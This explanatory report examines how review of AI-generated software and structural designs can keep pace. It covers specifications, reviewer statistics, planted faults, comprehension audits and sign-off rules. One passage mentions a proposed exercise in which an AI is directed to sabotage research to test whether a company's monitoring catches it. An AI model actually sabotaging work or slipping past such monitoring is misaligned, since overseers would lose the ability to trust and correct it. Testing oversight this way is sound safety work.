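Supporters of formal verification often argue that people only need to read the specification, because a machine checks the rest. This can save a great deal of reading, since GPT-5.5's median project in Ye and colleagues' study had more than 1,000 lines of proof for about 65 lines of code. Reviewers would still have many specifications to read, because the 43 projects had 2,705 of them for 743 functions, or between three and four per function.

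How much easier the reading becomes depends on the design:

| Design | What the specification might state | What it might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | The output is the product of the inputs | What happens if the product doesn't fit |
| Sorting program | The result is in order and has the same elements, equally often | Speed, and the order of records that compare as equal |
| Bus protocol | Every request gets a grant within four cycles, and no two grants overlap | What happens if a device withdraws its request |
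| Parser | Writing out a message and reading it back gives the original | Which malformed messages to reject |
| Booking page | A customer can notice and correct a wrong date | A definition of "can notice" that a solver could use |
| Floor beam | The beam can carry 20 kN per metre on pinned supports | The water tank, and how the contractor builds the supports |

The claim holds best for arithmetic. A fast multiplier may have thousands of gates, but its specification fits on one line, and the gaps are in predictable places, such as the largest and smallest numbers. The claim also holds well for protocols and parsers because each rule is short, although the reviewer has to judge whether the list is complete. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes how engineers have to gather these rules from prose, tables, diagrams and timing descriptions.

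Even simple arithmetic can need a specification as long as the code. One of the VeriContest problems is to reverse the digits of a 32-bit number and return 0 if the result doesn't fit. Serbanuta and colleagues' specification defines the reversal with a separate recursive function about as long as the program's loop. This function helps the reader because it works with numbers of unlimited size and so can't overflow. But it is a second program to check, and it could contain the same misunderstanding of the task as the first program.

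The claim fails when the hard part is finding out what people want. Yuan and colleagues examined about 400 faults in Python programs written by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most were recognisable from a plain-English description of the code, and 44 to 47 percent of these arose because the prompt hadn't specified the behaviour. A program might return a default value when the user would have wanted an error message. Anyone writing a formal specification from the same prompt would have to guess too. The researchers therefore built a system that translates the code into structured English and asks the user about suspicious lines.

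### Why nobody can prove a building safe in this sense

A structural calculation can be proved correct, but the proof applies to a model of the structure. For the 8 m beam from earlier, Lean could check every step of a proof that the beam is strong enough if its ends are fixed. The real beam has pinned ends and is overloaded, but the proof is still correct because its conclusion applies only to a beam with fixed ends.

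Proofs about circuits also rest on a model, in which every signal is either 0 or 1. Manufacturers work hard to make their chips match that model. They measure how their gates behave, use the same gates in millions of chips, and test the chips before selling them. A building, by contrast, is usually a one-off. Engineers sample the soil at a few points, the strength of concrete varies between batches, and the contractor may build a connection differently from the drawing.

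The loads are uncertain too. Design codes generally set them at levels unlikely to be exceeded during the structure's life, and then add safety factors. A structure that meets every clause still has a small probability of failure. Software could prove that a model of the building satisfies the code for every load within a stated range, which would be stronger than checking a few load cases. Someone still has to ask what will stand on the floor to find out whether the range includes the water tank.

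## How can human review keep up with more and harder designs?

Human review can keep up only if people stop checking everything with equal care, because AI has increased the number of designs much faster than the number of reviewers. Audits and planted faults take about the same effort however many designs a team produces, but they mainly show how well a review process works. Careful reading and second calculations find more faults, but take longer as designs grow. Nearly all the evidence comes from software.

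### The same attention over more code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the goal in April 2026, when about 90 percent of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work.

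| | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. If all the figures in the table share a baseline, the number of pull requests without a written human comment rose about fourfold. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so each reviewer may have had more than three times as much code to read.

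AI-labelled changes took about 20 percent longer than comparable changes to go from first human review to merging. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work didn't rise, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But people revert work only after someone notices a fault, and they were now looking less closely.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared merged pull requests in open-source AI projects from early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of the earlier rate for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for the rest. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output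 rose 2.8-fold. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, that growth alone would have cut the rate to about 35 percent. Reviewers may therefore be paying as much attention in total as before, but spreading it over far more code.

Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors instead of pull requests, so a few prolific people may account for it. Review dropped most clearly among 42 accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' work in early 2024 and less than 30 percent later.

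In the sample used in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, by contrast, the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. However, 40 percent of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who ran the agent. Whether independent review is more or less common for agents' work than for people's work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

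The largest reported delays come from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from 22,000 developers who use the company's software for tracking engineering work. As teams went from their lowest to their highest use of AI, the median time in review rose by 441.5 percent, and merges without any review rose by 31.3 percent. Time in review can include hours when nobody is reading the pull request, so it doesn't measure reviewers' effort. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Faros reports 58 percent more monthly incidents and 16 percent more merges per developer, which would suggest about a third more incidents per merge, but it reports an increase of 243 percent. These figures may describe different groups of teams.

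AI reviewers catch many faults, but they haven't clearly reduced human reviewers' workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers handled about 14 percent more comments per pull request, and 10 percent more pull requests, after their projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of those who answered the question about keeping up with reviews, 56 percent said it had become harder and 22 percent said it had become easier. Developers who used AI for reviewing reported no less difficulty than the others.

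### What reviewers say they do differently

Rahman and colleagues, whose survey of 239 practitioners appeared earlier, asked the same people how they review human-written and AI-written pull requests.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
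| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrites some of the difficult logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Asks for clarification of difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Stops reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The respondents use tests more when reviewing AI-written code but are less willing to approve a change because it has them. This makes sense if the AI also wrote the tests, since they can repeat the code's mistakes. When respondents ranked eight review activities by time spent, running the code ranked about one place higher for AI-written changes, and working out the intent from the description ranked about one place lower.

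Rewriting part of the logic is the closest software equivalent of a structural checker's second calculation. It gives the reviewer an answer that doesn't depend on the author's work, but the time it takes is proportional to the amount of logic, and only a fifth of respondents do it.

The ownership concern is mostly about whether anyone understands the change. For an AI-written change, 33.9 percent of respondents wanted the submitter to state that they could explain and maintain it, compared with 16.3 percent for a human-written one. Respondents were no keener to see a named maintainer on AI-written work than on human-written work.

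These describe good intentions, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. Some of those reviewers may have run the code and found nothing to say, but few could probably do that for twice as many changes.

### Smaller changes and riskier parts

Many teams limit the size of a change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a guideline that reviewers should read no more than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, 2,000 lines take ten hours to read, whether they arrive as one change or twenty. Splitting the work lets reviewers rest between sessions or share the reading, but the total reading still grows with the design. The author also has to divide the work sensibly, and somebody has to check that the pieces fit together.

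Splitting can go too far. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that large pull requests were prone to hidden bugs, but that very small ones were not the safest either. It suggests that reviewers see too little of the context around a tiny change, and it advises against setting a universal ideal size.

A team can also limit how many changes it receives. *Pomona* (2026) describes an AI tool at Bloomberg that opens deliberately small pull requests to improve existing code. The first team to adopt it started each one by hand and received 39 in three months. This keeps the reviewers' load steady but leaves some possible improvements undone.

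Reviewers can also save time by looking harder at the parts that could do the most damage. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are wrong, and reviewers have time to check 200 and catch 55 percent of the wrong ones they check. If they pick the 200 at random, they will see about 10 wrong changes and catch 5 or 6. If they use a risk score to pick 200 that include 30 wrong ones, they will catch 16 or 17. The other 20 wrong changes will go out unread, and the team won't learn about them unless it also reviews a random sample of the changes that weren't picked.

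*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes, so that low-risk ones do not have to wait for a person. Its median review time was 35 percent lower than the median for changes that people reviewed. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" lower, which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100 percent. Low-risk changes would probably have gone through faster anyway, and faster review is not evidence that the system lets few faults through.

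With this approach, the amount of review work grows only with the part of the design that counts as risky. That part will grow too, unless the team keeps raising the threshold for risk. A dormant fault like the one behind the Microsoft 365 outage also may not look risky during review.

### Evidence and disclosure from the author

Teams can also ask authors to do more before a reviewer gets involved. When Newman and colleagues asked developers to choose the two most helpful strategies apart from AI reviewing, 27 percent chose self-review before submission and 26 percent chose a better explanation of the change's purpose. These are opinions, and the study didn't measure whether either practice helped reviewers catch more faults. But the practices do address a problem that respondents reported. Among those who could compare, 49 percent said they now met authors who couldn't explain a change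 more often than before AI, while 26 percent said this happened less often.

The author needs more time to prepare evidence for a larger design. The reviewer's time depends on the number of claims to check, which may be far smaller than the number of lines. For a bug fix, the author could supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The reviewer can rerun it in a minute, although it shows only that the change fixes that case. For a structural calculation, the author could list every assumed support and load with the drawing it came from. The reviewer could then spot a missing load, such as a water tank, without repeating the arithmetic.

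Evidence that a reviewer can't rerun or trace is worth much less than evidence they can, because an AI can write a persuasive explanation of a wrong design. Of the 158 people who told Rahman and colleagues why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 25 complained of weak or misleading tests and explanations.

Disclosing AI use takes almost no effort, however large or complex the design. Reviewers seem to want it, since 35.6 percent of Rahman and colleagues' respondents chose a summary of what was generated and what was edited by hand as one of the most useful things to receive with an AI-written change. However, the experiments on labels gave mixed results, and a label becomes less informative as AI use spreads. Once 90 percent of changes carry it, as at He and colleagues' company, reviewers can't use it to identify which ones need more care. Knowing which parts the author had checked,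 and how, would help them more.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a contribution, study it, and then question its contributors at short notice. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. If they fail, the organisation must pause any release that depends on the work until they can show they understand it.

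The proposal is for companies that build the most advanced AI models, where researchers increasingly leave the code to AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a programming library with AI understood it less well than those who learned it without AI.

The number of audits doesn't depend on how much work an organisation produces. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

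1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 25 percent, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, but with a rate of 5 percent, the same chance requires 90 audits. A team that passes all 17 audits could still have a failure rate of up to about 16 percent (with 95 percent confidence). Each audit also needs experts who know the system, and audits will take longer as the work gets harder.

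No AI company has piloted these audits, so there is no evidence yet that they work. Even a good audit would miss many faults, since people can understand their own design and still be wrong about the problem. Knight and Leveson's students wrote their missile programs themselves and could presumably have explained them, but several still made the same geometry mistake.

### Planting faults to measure reviewers

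A team can measure its miss rate by slipping designs with known faults into the normal queue. If it plants 30 and reviewers accept 12, the estimated miss rate is 40 percent, and the true rate is probably between 25 and 58 percent. With 120 planted designs and 48 acceptances, the range narrows to between 32 and 49 percent. The team should also include designs known to be correct. Otherwise, it will not learn the false alarm rate and may reward reviewers who reject everything.

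The effort needed to test reviewers with planted faults depends on how precise the result has to be, not on how many designs the team handles. Someone has to prepare the faults, make sure none reaches users, and repeat the test whenever the AI that writes the designs changes. Reviewers also spend time on designs that nobody needs.

The reliability of the result depends on which faults are planted. Faults that people insert may be harder or easier to catch than an AI's own mistakes, and simple mechanical changes to code seem to imitate those mistakes poorly. The best faults to plant are probably ones that an AI made and earlier reviewers missed.

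Planted faults may also keep reviewers alert. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, told the American Society of Civil Engineers that if AI becomes right 98 percent of the time, it will be harder to find the other 2 percent. Reviewers who know that some of the designs under review contain planted faults have a reason to keep looking.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar exercise that Chan and colleagues proposed for AI companies, in which an AI is directed to sabotage research to see whether the company's oversight would catch it. As described, the exercise mainly tests automated monitoring, but a company could use the same method on its human reviewers.

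### How many faults has nobody found?

Two independent reviews of one design allow a rough estimate of the faults that both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests a catch rate of one half. If the second reviewer's 10 faults are half of the total, the design has 20. In general, the estimate is

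*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *c*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and *c* is the number in common. Together the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain unseen.

With numbers this small, the estimate is unstable. If the reviewers' findings had 5 faults in common, the estimate would be about 7 unseen faults, and with 7 in common, it would be about 2. The method also requires two complete reviews, so it takes more work as designs grow.

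More seriously, the formula assumes that a fault one reviewer has found is no easier for the other to find than any other fault. In practice, both tend to find the obvious ones, so the overlap is large and each reviewer looks more thorough than they are. Faults that neither could have found don't affect the calculation. If the design had 10 more faults that could be found only with a drawing neither reviewer had received, the estimate would still be 20, although the true number would be 30.

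The Django experiment by Shen and colleagues shows how far off the estimate can be. Of 55 wrong patches, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 and Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected 27, including 22 that both rejected. The formula gives 29 × 27 / 22, or about 36 wrong patches. The two models had rejected 34 between them, so a team would have concluded that about 2 remained, when there were actually 21. Many of those 21 are disputable, so the models may have made the same defensible judgement rather than missed the same errors, but the formula gives the same estimate either way.

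The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. But it can be too high if, for example, one reviewer concentrates on loads and the other on connections, because they will then find few of the same faults. A team that uses it should choose reviewers who work in different ways but check the same aspects of the design.

### Who answers for the design

Structural engineers use more independent checks when a failure would have worse consequences, as in the British highway rules described earlier. This is a form of risk-based review, but the engineers agree on the level of checking before detailed design starts.

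In *Calculation models*, the Institution of Structural Engineers, a British professional body, applies the same idea to AI language models. Engineers should check a model's work as they would an inexperienced graduate's, and whoever used the model remains responsible for the result. The Institution strongly discourages using AI in place of a human checker, and requires a competent chartered or licensed engineer to check the work and accept responsibility for it.

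For the higher categories of structure, the designer has to record which model they used, and the checker should not use the same model or any tool built on it. Many firms' in-house tools are built on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so two tools with different names can miss the same errors. This rule is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes, as they did when Ron and colleagues repeated the missile experiment.

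Some of the guidance is more dated. It advises engineers to tell the model not to calculate, and supports this with an answer that GPT-4 generated in June 2025. The best current models rarely fail on textbook mechanics, and their wrong assumptions are now a bigger concern. A checker who expects a graduate's mistakes may look for arithmetic slips and miss a support wrongly assumed to be fixed.

In the United States, the engineer who seals a design must have been in responsible charge of it, and an NSPE ethics case held that looking over finished AI drawings is not enough. Alastair MacGregor of the engineering firm WSP argues in an ASCE news article that AI workflows must leave engineers time to digest a solution before they stamp it. If engineers take the responsible charge requirement seriously, it limits how many designs one person can seal, no matter how quickly AI produces them.

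Software projects have looser rules or none. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories they examined. Of these policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 percent required human involvement, and 51 percent, or about 60, required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Newman and colleagues describe two extremes, the Debian project, whose guidelines require human review of every change, and the company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that humans must not review the code.

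Many software policies, like the structural guidance, hold people responsible for the AI-written work they submit. The structural rules go further by specifying who may check the work, how independent the checker must be and what must happen before construction starts. Structural engineers can also lose their professional licence, a penalty that open-source contributors don't face.

### Does a signature make anyone more careful?

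Signatures are meant to make people check more carefully by making them answerable for the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them and deferred less to automation. Having to sign also gives engineers a reason to refuse. An engineer who could lose a licence can tell an impatient client that the check needs another week, and a manager who overrules that engineer has to find someone else to sign.

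The argument against relying on a signature is that it gives the reviewer no more time, knowledge or control. Bodkin and colleagues discuss Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests and the same working day fits that description quite well. Approving a pull request is already a kind of signature, and at the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of approvals the typical reviewer gave without writing a comment doubled. If a fault gets through, the record will show who approved the change but not that they had only ten minutes to read it.

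Both effects are plausible, and which one is stronger probably depends on whether the signer can refuse without serious personal consequences. Nobody seems to have compared miss rates for reviewers who sign and those who don't.

What a signature certifies also matters. A British checker who signs for a major bridge must have built a separate analytical model of it, so anyone investigating a later fault can ask to see that model. An approved pull request usually shows only that someone clicked "approve". A software team could ask reviewers of its riskiest changes to record what they ran, which inputs they chose and what they expected to see. This record would take a few minutes per change and would be hard to fill in honestly without doing the check.
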